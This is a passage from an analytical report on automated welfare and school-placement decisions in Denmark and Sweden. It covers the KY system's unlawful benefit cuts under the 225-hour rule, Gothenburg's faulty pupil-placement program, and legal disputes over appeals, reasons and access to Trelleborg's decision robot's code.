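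Officials also had to know about the automatic cut. An official who assumed that nothing would happen until they completed the task would have had no reason to hurry, and might have left a doubtful case open to protect the applicant. Doubtful cases were also hard to check. Hedensted Kommune's *Notat om fokusrevision på 225-timers reglen* (2023) reports that poor communication between the job centre's system and KY made it much harder for the two offices to work together.

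| | Hearing letters to exempt people | Cuts without a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities notice the problem | End of 2020 for the cuts, March 2022 for KY's letters | January 2023 |
| Workaround | May to October 2022 | September 2022, repeated in January 2023 |
| Municipalities reopen cases and repay | By May 2022 all had begun | Finished by December 2023 |
| Planned redesign of KY | Early January 2024 | Early January 2024 |

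The workaround for the second fault came several months before KL told STAR about the fault. KOMBIT prepared it to make sure the process was lawful, while helping STAR answer the ombudsman's questions. So the investigation probably led to an improvement well before the ombudsman issued a statement. But the workaround protected only future recipients. The search for people who had already lost money came after the auditors had found such people in the case files.

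### How much money people lost

The authorities published three sets of figures, and the averages in the table are calculated from them.

| Group | Number | Total, kroner | Average, kroner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarried people cut while exempt | About 5,700 cases | 19 million | 3,300 per case |
| Married people cut while apparently exempt | 234 people | 1.8 million | 7,700 per person |
| People cut without a prior decision | 500 to 1,000 people | 13 million | 13,000 to 26,000 per person |

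A loss of 3,300 kroner equals about three months of cuts for an unmarried person on the highest rate, and about six months for someone on a lower rate. The average loss was larger among married people, probably because a spouse could lose the whole benefit. These 234 people lived in 73 municipalities, so the problem was not confined to a few badly run offices. STAR found them by analysing its own data in April 2023. Nearly 76 per cent had already got all their money back, and municipalities still had to check the cases of 55 people.

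The figure for unmarried people is approximate. Beskæftigelsesministeriet warned that an exact total would be hard to produce because municipalities were still reassessing cases. Hedensted Kommune alone went through the cases of 1,126 exempt unmarried people. Hummelgaard, then employment minister, had earlier given parliament a register-based estimate that did not fully cover repayments municipalities had made as one-off payments.

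The cuts without a decision are harder to count. KOMBIT's *Korrektioner af sager vedr. 225-timersreglen* (2023) lists 3,147 corrected cases worth 12.65 million kroner, and Næstved municipality reported another 60 worth about 408,000 kroner. Each case is one month's payment to one person, so the average correction was about 4,070 kroner a month. That is nearly four times the 1,090 kroner that an unmarried person could lose in 2023, perhaps because many of these people were married and lost their whole benefit. Several municipalities gave no reason for their corrections, so some of the money may also be unrelated to missing decisions.

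KL's *Opfølgning på fejl i administrationen af 225-timersreglen* (2023) estimated that the missing decisions had affected between 500 and 1,000 people, about five per cent of the roughly 13,600 whose benefits municipalities had reduced under the rule while using KY. BDO found no decision letter in 16 per cent of the reductions it examined. The auditors chose cases because they looked informative, so their figure is probably too high for the country as a whole. But KL's estimate relied on municipalities checking their own work, and 15 of the 98 reported no such errors.

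People who were exempt had a right to the money that the municipalities withheld. People whose benefits were cut without a decision might have lost the same amount after a proper decision, but the municipalities still had to repay them. One person could belong to two of the three groups, so adding the groups together would not give a reliable number of victims.

### What the auditors found

BDO's audit, published in April 2023, covered more than the two faults. The auditors reviewed 300 cases from 20 municipalities and interviewed staff and managers. They found 11 significant types of error, five of which had serious consequences for people's payments and legal rights.

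Of the 300 cases, 142 involved a reduced benefit. Only 66 per cent of the people affected had received a warning six months ahead, while 83 per cent had received a hearing letter and 84 per cent a decision. The auditors judged that 28 people had wrongly lost money at some point, mostly because staff had not registered an exemption or another relevant fact, or had let it expire.

The errors had different origins:

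| What went wrong | Kind of error |
|---|---|
| KY reduced the payment whether or not an official had decided | Software |
| KY created the decision task too late | Software |
| Some hearing letters listed enough hours but stated that there were too few | Software, or the way staff and KY handled the hours |
| Job centres recorded an exemption in meeting notes but not in the field that KY used | Data entry |
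| Staff did not register illness or parental leave, which gave people longer to reach 225 hours | Data entry |
| Nobody reviewed an exemption before it expired | Manual routine |
| Staff did not postpone the cut when the warning was late | Manual routine |

Municipalities had automated the consequences of an entry more thoroughly than the checks on it, so most of the trouble in the table shouldn't be put down to human error. A missing entry did more damage because KY acted on it without anyone checking. An official who forgot a decision letter in a paper-based office might only have delayed the cut, whereas KY made the cut without the letter, which was unlawful.

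The auditors thought KY handled the letters reliably for people who stayed on the benefit without interruptions, exemptions or extensions. It had more trouble with people who moved in and out of work. Someone in a temporary job with a wage subsidy on the day a warning was due might get no warning, because they were not registered as a recipient that day. Others received a hearing letter based on a warning that was three or four years old, which left them about a month to find the missing hours. It is unfortunate that errors were more likely for people with irregular work, because the rule was supposed to reward people for taking small jobs.

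KY also gave job centres less information than some had before. Under the previous system, municipalities could buy a connection that showed caseworkers how many hours a person had worked and whether a cut was approaching. KY had no such connection, so caseworkers often did not know who had received a warning, even though the law required them to give these people guidance at every meeting. The auditors found no sign of special guidance in 60 per cent of the cases with a warning.

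A few municipalities compensated with careful manual work. In one, the benefit office checked each case at least ten weeks before the cut, compared KY's hours with another income register and calculated the date by hand. It then asked the job centre to look for missing exemptions and confirm that staff had discussed the rule at every meeting. If staff had not, the municipality postponed the cut. BDO found fewer errors in municipalities with extensive checks like these, but the checks repeated much of the work that KY was supposed to take over.

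### Treating silence as consent

A hearing letter is a good safeguard when an official has already examined a case and wants to know whether anything is missing. KY sent the letters before anyone had examined the case, so for exempt people the letter was often the main check on the job centre's records. BDO's review included 123 cases where a municipality had sent a hearing letter, and only 51 of them contained evidence that staff had looked into the person's information at that stage.

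The benefit office then treated silence as confirmation that the records were right, but silence is weak evidence of that. People might not reply because the cut is correct, but they might also find the letter confusing, assume that the municipality knows about their illness, or be too unwell to open their post. The last two explanations are especially likely among people whom the job centre has exempted for limited capacity to work. Those who could write back had a chance to stop the error, so the cuts probably fell most heavily on those who couldn't. This is an inference, because no published figures compare people who replied with those who didn't.

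People rarely objected later either. The auditors found complaints to the caseworker in only two of the cases where payments were cut, although 28 of the cuts were wrongful. They suspected that people could not work out what the decisions were based on. KL also took the very low number of appeals as a sign that recipients found the rule hard to understand. A manager who judged KY by the number of complaints would have wrongly concluded that it worked very well.

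### Whom the authorities held responsible

Beskæftigelsesministeriet and STAR both maintained that municipalities were responsible for making sure their IT followed the law. In a June 2023 letter to KL, STAR (2023) criticised KY's "unlawful system support" and asked when municipalities would get a reliable solution that did not need manual workarounds.

KL accepted that KY's set-up had caused the cuts made without decisions, and called those cuts unacceptable. But it also blamed the rule, which it considered one of the hardest to interpret and administer. KL and KOMBIT said they could not redesign KY until STAR had explained how to interpret the law, and they received the last explanation only in mid-May 2023. The ministry partly agreed about the rule, writing that the number of errors also showed how complex it was and that the government should reconsider it (Beskæftigelsesministeriet,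 2023).

The complexity explains some of the errors, such as miscounted hours, but not the automatic cut. The instruction to wait for an official's decision before reducing a payment is simple, and KOMBIT did not need a legal clarification to know it was required.

STAR's part in the first fault received less attention. STAR required the end date, but the minister blamed KY in a letter of May 2022 without mentioning this. STAR may not have known how KY would use the date, and KOMBIT may not have known how casually job centres entered it. Still, an agency that requires a piece of data for every exemption should find out what other systems use it for.

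The municipalities were legally responsible but could do little individually to change the software. For example, Borgerrådgiveren (2023), Copenhagen's citizens' adviser, found that a letter about the 225-hour rule referred to a "type of benefit" without naming it. The benefit office replied that it could not readily change the phrase, because KOMBIT had written the letter for the whole country. If Copenhagen, Denmark's largest municipality, could not easily correct a phrase, a small municipality could hardly stop an automatic cut and could only check every case by hand.

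In a statement, the Folketingets Ombudsmand found it worrying that so many people had wrongly lost money. The number and nature of the errors also raised serious questions about whether anyone had done enough, before municipalities started using KY, to ensure that it would support lawful decisions, including by working out which manual steps had to accompany the automatic ones. The ombudsman did not single out one culprit. The ombudsman nevertheless closed the investigation, because the authorities were already correcting the errors and further inquiries were unlikely to speed this up.

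This division of responsibility fits the more general argument in *Styring af myndigheders teknologianvendelse* (Røhl, 2023) that Danish law and ombudsman practice mostly concern one decision by one official in one authority, whereas automated casework depends on how the system works and on data from elsewhere. In Jens's case, STAR required the date, a job centre entered it, KOMBIT's system sent the letter and a benefit office made the decision. Someone who investigated only the last step would find an official who had followed the records and given Jens a chance to reply.

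### The end of the rule

By December 2023 the municipalities had repaid about 13 million kroner to people whose benefits KY had cut without a decision. They had also checked the cases of all 55 married people and repaid those whose benefits they had wrongly cut, according to Halsboe-Jørgensen (2023), the employment minister. STAR considered the follow-up satisfactory. By then, KL had told STAR that it had no reason to think the problems were limited to the 20 audited municipalities, according to STAR's *En fortsat dialog om administrationen og understøttelsen af 225-timersreglen* (2023).

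The permanent solution was a new decision process in KY, which KOMBIT's *Status på videreudvikling af Kommunernes Ydelsessystem* (2023) scheduled for early January 2024. An official would have to check the date of the cut and send the person a decision before a recalculation could reduce the payment. KOMBIT also planned new letters, better overviews for caseworkers and reports to help managers find errors. No published follow-up seems to have tested whether the new process worked.

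The planned release would have been in use for only about 18 months, because the cash assistance reform abolished the 225-hour rule on 1 July 2025, nearly nine years after the rule took effect. The repeal removed the source of these errors, but municipalities still use KY for their other benefit rules. In January 2023 STAR asked KL whether KY could also reduce payments in other areas without a decision. KL promised to answer once it had heard from KOMBIT, but the letters about repayments later that year dealt only with the 225-hour rule.

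## Reasons and appeals when software has decided

Few people complained about the wrongful cuts in Denmark, so complaints did little to expose the faults in KY. To contest a decision, a person has to know about it, get reasons they can check, and complain in time to someone who can change it. Swedish and Danish law provide most of this for people on social assistance. But the rules deal with one decision at a time, and a faulty program can make the same mistake in every case.

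### Notice and reasons in Sweden

The general rules in Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act (*Förvaltningslag*, Svensk författningssamling, 2017) apply to ordinary social assistance decisions, whether a caseworker or software makes them.

Under section 25, the municipality must show the applicant all the material that matters to the decision and give them time to comment before it decides, unless this is obviously unnecessary. It usually is if the municipality has only the applicant's own form. That changes when a program finds something in a register that the applicant did not mention. Suppose the unemployment fund paid Anna, the applicant from the first example, 2,000 kronor by mistake, and she has already sent the money back. The register still shows the payment. If a program subtracts it and decides within a minute, Anna has no chance to explain before the decision. The program should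 stop and ask her, so some decisions will take days however fast the software is.

Section 33 requires the municipality to tell the applicant as soon as possible exactly what it has decided and how to appeal. Section 34 extends this to anyone else who may appeal and asks to see the decision. If the decision affects someone's situation more than slightly, section 32 also requires the municipality to give reasons, stating the rules it applied and the circumstances that determined its decision.

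Software that follows fixed rules should be good at giving reasons, because it can print the exact rule and figure that produced the outcome. How useful those reasons are depends largely on who writes the letter template. Someone who agreed a plan last month can see that something is wrong if the refusal states that they have no active plan, but they have nothing to check if it states only that they do not meet the requirements for income support. Partial approvals can be just as uninformative. A letter that gives Anna a total of 10,420 kronor may not mention that the program counted her rent only up to the municipality's benchmark.

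*What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019) argues that authorities should hold computer-aided decisions to the standard of explanation that administrative law already sets for human ones. That seems a fair standard for a single decision, and a program with fixed rules can meet it. But even an excellent letter explains only one case, so Anna can't learn from hers that 300 other people had the same deduction, although that would be the best sign that the program was at fault.

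Section 31 requires the municipality to document who made each written decision. When software decides, there may be nobody to name, and Swedish law allows the name to be left out. This does limited harm, since the committee stays responsible and the applicant can appeal to the same court. Leaving the name out is arguably more honest than naming an assigned official who never opened the application. The missing name may also be an applicant's only clue that software decided, because the Act does not require the municipality to tell them.

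Even that clue could disappear, because the Tax Agency has proposed dropping the requirement to name the decision-maker in notices (Skatteverket's *Slopat krav på uppgift om beslutsfattare i underrättelser om beslut*). The agency made more than 32 million decisions in 2019, many of them automatically. The proposal was out for consultation in May 2024, when Tjernberg (2024) replied for Lund University's law faculty.

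An appeal must reach the municipality within three weeks of the day the applicant received the decision. The applicant must appeal in writing, but only needs to identify the decision and the change they want. A late appeal still counts if faulty appeal instructions caused the delay. The municipality must also help people look after their interests, and use an interpreter for anyone who needs one to do so. These conditions are manageable for someone who spots a mistake straight away.

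### Notice and reasons in Denmark

The Danish duty to send a hearing letter is narrower than the one in section 25. An authority must send a letter if it relies on important information that counts against a person who does not know the authority has it. The authority must also give reasons for any written decision that does not fully grant what the person asked for.

*Beslutningsunderstøttende algoritmer i det offentlige* (Næsborg-Andersen, Ullits and Hammerslev, 2023) states that the reasons for a decision must cover the legal rules, the relevant facts and any assessment the official made. Referring to "an overall assessment" is never enough. The more complex or intrusive the decision, the more detail the authority must give. It must also respond to the person's objections, including any that the software's assessment is wrong.

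That last duty is difficult for an official who does not know how the software reached its result. An official could in principle trace a cut under KY's fixed rules to an exemption's end date. This is harder with the learned model that Næsborg-Andersen and colleagues discuss, which job centres used to sort newly unemployed people by their risk of long-term unemployment. Caseworkers could not always see why it had put someone in a particular group, so they would have struggled to defend the result in a letter.

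It can be hard to know whether there is a decision to appeal. Copenhagen's citizens' adviser (Borgerrådgiveren) began looking into KY's letters in March 2023 and reported the results in *Egen drift-undersøgelse af Beskæftigelses- og Integrationsforvaltningens anvendelse af automatiserede afgørelser mv* (2025). KY contained 200 standard letters, 169 of them part of an automated process. The adviser asked which ones were decisions. In September 2023 the city's employment administration said that the monthly payment notice was a fully automated decision, but in October 2024 it said that this was true only for flex-job subsidies, which go to people with a reduced capacity for work. One letter about the 225-hour rule had included appeal instructions even though the administration did not consider it a decision.

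The administration identified three kinds of letter as fully automated decisions, including those on the ceiling for cash assistance. If a large city needed a year and a half to work this out, recipients could hardly have done so within the time allowed for a complaint. People whose payments KY cut without any decision had even less information on which to base a complaint.

The adviser criticised the administration for getting an overview of the letters only because of the investigation. A planned correction to one letter would replace "type of benefit" with "your assistance". The adviser found that this could confuse people who receive more than one benefit and might not satisfy the duty to give reasons.

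### Two routes of appeal in Sweden

Applicants for social assistance can make an ordinary appeal, the stronger of Sweden's two routes. If the municipality has refused 900 kronor of Anna's rent, the court can grant her that amount. She does not have to show that a program made a mistake, or even that one was involved, because the court can recalculate her assistance from her bills. A further appeal, to an administrative court of appeal, requires that court's permission.

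The other route is a legality review, in which the court can only annul an unlawful decision. In a case before Gothenburg's administrative court (Förvaltningsrätten i Göteborg, 2024), a single mother wanted her daughter to start at the school where her ten-year-old son had a place. The city put the girl in a different school because it ranked four other pupils with "guaranteed places" first. The court found that the city's own rules ranked siblings first and did not allow this exception. It annulled the placement on 17 June, but it could not consider the mother's request for a place at her son's school.

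On the same day, a second judgment from Förvaltningsrätten i Göteborg (2024) found the same fault in the city's ranking. Neither judgment could help a third family that the city had treated the same way but that had not gone to court.

The Administrative Procedure Act's rules on hearing people, giving reasons and explaining how to appeal also don't apply when a municipal decision is open only to legality review, although another law may restore them. So people have the fewest guarantees where court review is most limited, which supports the 2022 rule that committees can't delegate such decisions to software.

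In a legality review, the complainant first has to show that the decision is unlawful, but the burden of proof can shift. In the mother's case, the court explained that the municipality has some responsibility for the investigation and, depending on the decision and the complaint, must be able to account for what it based the decision on. The court took this principle from a 2010 ruling by the Supreme Administrative Court, made ten years before Gothenburg first placed pupils with software.

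### How Gothenburg's program placed pupils

The clearest Swedish court test of a faulty public algorithm involved schools rather than social assistance. The fullest account is a chapter in Vinge and Fjaestad's *Algorithmic Rule* (2025) by Charlotta Kronblad, a former lawyer who researches digital transformation at the University of Gothenburg. Her son was one of the pupils involved, and she took the city to court. She is therefore not a neutral witness, but the city's auditors later confirmed her main claims about the program.

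Until 2020, administrators placed pupils manually, using spreadsheets. The Education Act gives pupils the school their parents choose, unless this would deny another child a justified claim to a school near home. If a municipality ranks pupils by distance, case law requires it to use the walking or cycling distance. Gothenburg's program used straight-line distance, even though a large river divides the city.

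An invented example shows how the mistake spread. Ali lives on the south bank, 900 metres in a straight line from a school on the north bank, but six kilometres away on foot. Britta lives on the north bank and has a 1,200-metre walk to the same school. The program ranks Ali as closer and gives him a place he doesn't want. Britta loses the place she wanted and goes to another school, where she may displace a third child. One wrong distance can therefore lead to three wrong placements.

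The city published the placements on its website on 30 April 2020. About a hundred children from Majorna, a district in the city centre, were placed at Lindholmen, across the river, a journey by tram, bus and boat. The pupils in Kronblad's son's class were split among eight schools, and four children from one block were assigned to four of them. Some children were assigned schools more than ten kilometres away. In early summer the school administration admitted that it had ignored the city's own limit of eight kilometres, and offered to fix the placements of the 450 children placed beyond it.

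### What the courts and the auditors did

Kronblad sued in May 2020, asking the administrative court to review the legality of the whole process and the code behind it, rather than only her son's placement. She argued that if the court had found the code unlawful, the city would have had to place all the children again.

Her two main claims were that software had made the decisions, which municipal law did not allow until 2022, and that the program had used straight-line distances and disregarded parents' choices. Her evidence was a list of actual placements and an analysis of how the program must have worked to produce them. She didn't have the program, although she had asked the city for it in about 20 emails, according to her article for the European think tank FEPS (2025).

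The city replied that the system had only supported its officials and that it had done its best to take parents' choices into account. It submitted no evidence for this. The court still ruled that Kronblad had to disprove the city's account and show that the placements "were made by computer software and not by municipal delegates". The court found her analysis insufficient, and she lost the case.

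This test was very hard for someone outside the administration to meet. The city could easily have shown how its system worked, and the court could have requested the program or shifted the burden of proof, as the 2010 ruling allowed. But the program would have settled only the question of how the city measured distances. To show whether the officials really decided anything, Kronblad would also have needed evidence of what they did with the results. The court had a more technical difficulty too, because legality review examines a decision, and Kronblad wanted a ruling on the program behind thousands of them.

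The administrative court of appeal refused to hear the case, so Kronblad turned to the Supreme Administrative Court. While she was waiting, the city's auditors published the evidence she had lacked. They found that:

- the program used straight-line distances and took too little account of parents' choices
- some of the school addresses were wrong
- head teachers and the software developers had warned the administration
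- staff had made only a few spot checks before publishing the placements
- the official who formally made the decisions had not seen those that went against parents' choices, although the administration's rules required staff to refer them to a supervisor

The last finding seriously weakens the city's claim that the program was only decision support. Kronblad sent the report to the Supreme Administrative Court, which refused to hear the case and gave no reasons. No court ruled on whether the program was lawful.

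The auditors gave the school committee their most serious grade of criticism and made two recommendations, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad* (2021). They still recommended that the council discharge the committee from liability.

Their report also attributed the lack of checks to the administration's worry that staff might be tempted to alter individual placements. This worry had some basis, since Göteborgs Stad's *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (2020) announced that an external review had found improper pressure on individuals from parents, managers and politicians. But staff could have read the placements without being able to change them, and a look at the map would have shown that something had gone wrong.

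In Göteborgs Stad's *Skolval 2020* (2020), published that August, the director of schools had already apologised and promised placement rules that followed the Education Act more clearly, better planning of places, and more information for the politicians on the committee. These promises did little for the pupils the city had already placed. According to Kronblad, about 700 of them spent their entire lower secondary education at the wrong school. She puts the total number of wrongly placed children in the thousands, but an exact figure would require rerunning the placements with the right rules.

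The auditors were better than the courts at finding the fault because they could examine the administration from the inside, but they had no power to move a child to another school. The courts, which could annul placements, never examined the program.

An applicant for social assistance is in a stronger position than Kronblad was, because they can win their own assistance through an ordinary appeal without proving anything about the program. But Kronblad was trying to correct everyone's placement, and an ordinary appeal can't correct everyone's assistance decision either.

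### One fault and a thousand people

Governments have relied on the right of appeal as a safeguard for automated decisions. The Swedish government argued that the Administrative Procedure Act offers enough protection under Article 22 of the GDPR, partly because it gives people this right. A Danish justice ministry report took a similar view of complaints to a higher authority where a human looks at the case, and Copenhagen's administration pointed to the appeal instructions in its automated letters. Legal scholars have questioned the Swedish position, as Persson, Wenander and Carlin pointed out in *En väl fungerande ordning för val och beslutsfattande*, their reply to the government's inquiry on behalf of Lund's law faculty.

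Suppose several Swedish municipalities use the same program, and an update accidentally removes the rule that disregards a quarter of Anna's wages. A thousand recipients earn as much as she does and qualify for the same rule, so each of them loses 1,000 kronor a month.

The two complaints in the Danish audit of the 225-hour rule give a rough idea of how many recipients would appeal. They are 1.4 per cent of the 142 cases with a reduced benefit, or 7.1 per cent of the 28 wrongful cuts if both came from that group. The table applies both rates to the thousand recipients and assumes that everyone who appeals wins.

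| | 1.4% appeal | 7.1% appeal | Municipalities correct every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who get their money | 14 | 71 | 1,000 |
| Repaid for one month, kronor | 14,000 | 71,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Still missing, kronor | 986,000 | 929,000 | 0 |

The rates come from another country and a small sample that the auditors did not choose at random, and they include informal complaints to a caseworker. The real share of people who appeal could be several times higher without changing the conclusion. Even if 300 out of 1,000 people appealed, the other 700 would still be missing their money.

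The few people who appeal may have a good chance of success. The Danish appeals board has changed or sent back more than half of the flex-job subsidy cases it received. This doesn't mean that half of all such decisions are wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good reason.

Monthly decisions make the problem worse. If Anna discovers the fault after six months, she has lost 6,000 kronor, but the three-week deadline has passed for every decision except the latest, so her appeal can recover only 1,000. She will get the other 5,000 only if the municipality is willing to reopen its earlier decisions. Unless someone repairs the program, she will have to appeal again next month.

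Recipients also have difficulty discovering that they share a problem. In Gothenburg, parents phoned one another on the evening the placements came out, and over the long weekend they realized that the problem affected far more than one class. Kronblad concludes that people need to compare many decisions to detect a systematic error. Parents of classmates can do this easily, but people on social assistance often don't know anyone else who receives it, and comparing decisions would mean showing a stranger their income and rent.

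The appeals may not reveal the pattern either. Under section 39, a municipality can correct an obvious error in an appealed decision before it sends the case to the court. Anna then gets her money sooner, but the court has little left to decide. If 14 appeals are spread across several municipalities, each office may see only one or two and treat them as isolated mistakes.

### Correcting every case at once

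Defenders of automation reasonably reply that software makes it possible to find and correct every affected case. If a caseworker miscalculates Anna's wage deduction, the municipality learns little about the other 999 recipients. If a program makes the same mistake, the municipality knows that everyone in the same circumstances is affected. It can find them, recalculate their assistance and pay them, including those who never noticed the error. A single appeal could therefore lead to far more corrections than an appeal against a caseworker's decision.

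Swedish law supports such a correction. Section 38 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires an authority to change a decision that it considers obviously wrong in an important respect, if it can do so quickly and simply and without disadvantage to any individual party. The section sets no time limit, and nobody has to request the change. All thousand decisions in the example would probably qualify. The protection is deliberately one-sided. Under section 37, an authority normally cannot reverse a favourable decision unless the decision or the rules allowed for that, urgent safety reasons require it, or the person gave false or misleading information. If the program had paid everyone 1,000 kronor too much, the municipality could not simply rerun the calculation and change all the decisions.

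The Danish repayments are some evidence that mass correction works, because they reached people who had never complained. They were slower than expected in theory, partly because municipalities had to reassess individual cases where someone might have been exempt. These cases needed individual review because a new calculation can't establish whether a person was well enough to work three years ago.

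Mass correction is therefore most promising for errors like the one in Anna's wages, where the right answer follows from figures the municipality has kept. It is much harder when the correct decision would require discretion, and hardest when people compete for the same thing. Gothenburg could not have given Britta her place back without moving Ali or another child, which became more difficult once term had started. Paying Anna the social assistance she is owed, by contrast, takes nothing from another applicant.

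The main weakness is that someone has to trace one person's complaint back to the program. Section 38 applies only once the municipality itself considers a decision wrong, and the Act does not explicitly require it to look for other decisions with the same error, so a municipality that loses Anna's appeal can pay her 1,000 kronor and treat the matter as closed.

Kronblad proposes that authorities should bear the burden of proof in cases about algorithms, and that courts should be able to review the code itself. Both changes would have helped her in 2020. They would do less for recipients who never find out that their assistance is too low, because someone still has to start a case. A simpler rule that might help them more would require a municipality that corrects an automated decision to check whether the program has made the same mistake elsewhere. In the example, Anna's appeal would then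 return a million kronor for the month instead of a thousand.

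## Disputes over access to the code and to an explanation

Kronblad never obtained the program that placed Gothenburg's pupils. Two people who wanted to know how Trelleborg's robot worked got further. Fredrik Ramel, a journalist at Swedish public radio, asked for the source code, and a court made the municipality release it. Simon Vinge, chief economist of the union Akademikerförbundet SSR, asked for an explanation that someone who can't program could follow. The municipality showed him a film and later sent screenshots and a flow chart, but he still could not tell what would make the robot refuse an application.

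In *Tracking algorithms in the social welfare system*, the media researcher Anne Kaun (2020) concludes from the two disputes that algorithms in social welfare had no stable definition, and that the people involved were still negotiating one. Trelleborg described its robot as decision support. Ramel treated it as a record that the municipality held, and Vinge as a way of making decisions that the municipality ought to explain. The difference mattered in practice because Swedish law gives everyone a right to records but far fewer people a right to an explanation.

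### Ramel's request for the source code

Ramel first discussed the code with Trelleborg and then contacted the Danish company that had written it. The company sent him back to the municipality, which owned the software. In autumn 2019 he formally requested the code under the rules on public access to official records, which date from 1766. According to AlgorithmWatch, Trelleborg replied that the code was not an official record and, after Ramel appealed, argued that it was a trade secret.

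The administrative court of appeal in Gothenburg ruled for Ramel on 21 February 2020. It noted that the company had developed the software for Trelleborg's specific needs and that the municipality now owned it, rather than licensing it from a company that could still exploit it commercially. The court also found that disclosure would harm no one.

This reasoning gives access only limited protection, because a municipality that licenses a standard product could still argue that publication would harm the supplier. Four companies dominated the Swedish market for case management systems when Svensson interviewed staff about the systems. The public's access to the rules may therefore depend on a contract that a purchasing department signed years earlier. A municipality that wants to be open can avoid the problem by insisting on ownership when it buys the software.

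The code consisted of 136,000 lines in 127 files. Some files seemed to contain rules that the robot no longer used, and the code interacted with other programs that the journalists did not have. Without the data the robot worked on, the journalists could not be certain what the rules did, though with a lot of effort they could begin to outline a general decision tree. Vinge said that having the code did not change anything.

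That seems too pessimistic about code in general. Someone who read Gothenburg's program could have checked whether it measured distances in a straight line. Reading code can also reveal limits that no politician adopted, such as a ceiling on phone bills that began as one caseworker's habit. But code is most useful to people who have a specific question and know how to look for the answer, and few applicants for social assistance do.

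### Personal data in the code

After the ruling, journalists working with the weekly *Dagens Samhälle* also asked for the code. Trelleborg forwarded their request to the Danish company, which supplied the files without anyone checking them first. The files contained the names and personal identity numbers of about 250 people who seemed to have been in contact with the municipality about welfare, as well as information about care that elderly people received at home.

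The data seemed to have been in the code since 2017. Trelleborg began to investigate how it got there. The municipality also reported the leak, according to a headline in J++'s *Algorithm investigations* (2020), a list of articles by the data journalists who examined the code. The municipality had filmed a caseworker at work to build the robot, so details from real cases could have stayed in the files, but this is a guess.

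The leak is a weak argument for keeping code secret. The personal data should not have been in the code, and the subcontractors who worked on the code could already see it. Secrecy had hidden the mistake for about three years. The court presumably did not know about the data when it found that disclosure would harm no one.

A municipality needs to check code for personal data before releasing it. Nobody could reliably check 136,000 lines by reading them, but a simple search would have found many of the Swedish identity numbers, because they have a fixed format. Names and notes about home care are harder to find automatically, so it is safer to keep real cases out of the code and test the robot on invented ones.

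### Vinge's request for an explanation

Vinge's dispute began earlier, in June 2018, and lasted longer. He asked Trelleborg for "meaningful information" about how the robot made decisions, and had several conversations and meetings with its staff about what that might include. They showed him a short film about the process. He then decided he wanted screenshots of the program that caseworkers used.

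After almost a year without an answer, he complained to JO in September 2019 about the delay and the municipality's failure to provide meaningful information. The union's main argument was a democratic one, that people can't exercise their rights if they can't find out how an authority makes automated decisions about them. It also insisted that the information had to make sense to people who could not program. Separately, it objected that the robot had no authority to decide anything, regardless of what the municipality disclosed.

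Vinge then received the screenshots and the flow chart. One image showed the robot's decision tree as it appeared in UiPath, the software used to build it. Vinge told AlgorithmWatch, "I still don't know which parameters lead to a declined application." Trelleborg said it had provided all the information he had asked for.

Both may have been right. Public access gives anyone a right to records that an authority already holds, but Trelleborg may not have had a document that explained the robot in plain language. The GDPR can require an authority to explain the logic of an automated decision, but only to the person whose data it uses. Vinge had not applied for social assistance, so he probably had no right to an explanation. An applicant would have had a better claim, although Trelleborg could have replied that it made no fully automated decisions.

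By autumn 2020 the union had heard nothing from JO, and there seems to be no published decision on the complaint. It is therefore unclear whether JO thought a screenshot was enough. JO could have criticised Trelleborg but could not have ordered it to write an explanation.

The EU Court of Justice has since come close to the union's view. Its February 2025 ruling in case C-203/22 concerned a woman in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

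The ruling would help Anna more than it would help Vinge, because it covers people subject to an automated decision. It does not settle whether Article 22 applies to fixed rules that involve no profiling. But it suggests that a municipality could not satisfy an applicant's right to an explanation by sending 136,000 lines of code.

### What each document would tell an applicant

None of these documents is enough by itself, as another invented fault in Anna's case shows. Anna has received income support for eight months in a row, so the municipality should ignore a quarter of her 4,000 kronor in wages. Suppose the office moved to a new case management system two months ago and the robot counts only the months recorded there. It finds two months instead of eight, deducts the full 4,000 kronor and pays her 1,000 kronor too little.

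| Document | What Anna could learn | What she still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The rule about a quarter of wages is there and is correct | That the robot counted two months in her case |
| Decision tree | The robot deducts wages before it approves a payment | Whether the deduction follows the rule |
| Screenshot of another case | What a caseworker sees on the screen | Anything about her own case |
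| Reasons that state only the deduction | The robot deducted 4,000 kronor | That it should have deducted 3,000, unless she knows the rule |

The code in this example contains no mistake. If a programmer had instead left out the wage rule, an expert could find the fault by comparing the code with the law, but Anna's letter would look the same. To find either fault, she needs to know what the law requires, what rule the robot applies and which figures it used for her. She can then check those figures against what she knows about her own life.

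A better letter could give Anna nearly all of this in two sentences, stating that the municipality ignores a quarter of a person's wages after six months in a row on income support, and that it has counted two months for her. She would see the mistake immediately and would not need the code.

Even a very good letter can't settle questions that require discretion, such as whether Anna had an acceptable reason for not having an activity plan. To settle that, she would need the notes from her meetings and an official willing to reconsider them.

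Outsiders could also learn a lot by giving the robot invented applications and comparing the results with the law. Bergmark and Stranz did something similar with caseworkers. Testing can reveal a fault even when the code is hard to read, but the right to see official records may not include a right to run a program.

A 2024 case suggests one limit to that right. *HFD 2024 not. 35* (Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen, 2024), a note from Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court, concerns a person who asked the administrative court of appeal in Sundsvall to display some programs on a screen in compiled form, which a computer can run. The court of appeal had received the programs as readable source code and did not use a compiler that could convert them, so it held no document in the form the person wanted. Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen (2024) rejected an appeal against a decision that the Sundsvall court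 made on the same day, apparently in the same case.

A municipality is in a different position, because it runs its robot every day. But letting someone test a program goes further than showing it to them, and a municipality could reasonably refuse to let strangers experiment on a system connected to live payments. It could instead set up a separate copy with invented data, which would also be useful to its own staff.

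### Wrong information in a Danish impact assessment

A dispute in Denmark raised the question of whether an authority may correct documents before the public sees them. In 2023 Udbetaling Danmark, a national benefits authority that also carries out checks on cash assistance, told the Danish data protection agency about six control systems that used AI. A journalist obtained the authority's answers and, in April 2024, asked for the underlying documents, including the impact assessment, which described the checks and assessed the risks to people's rights.

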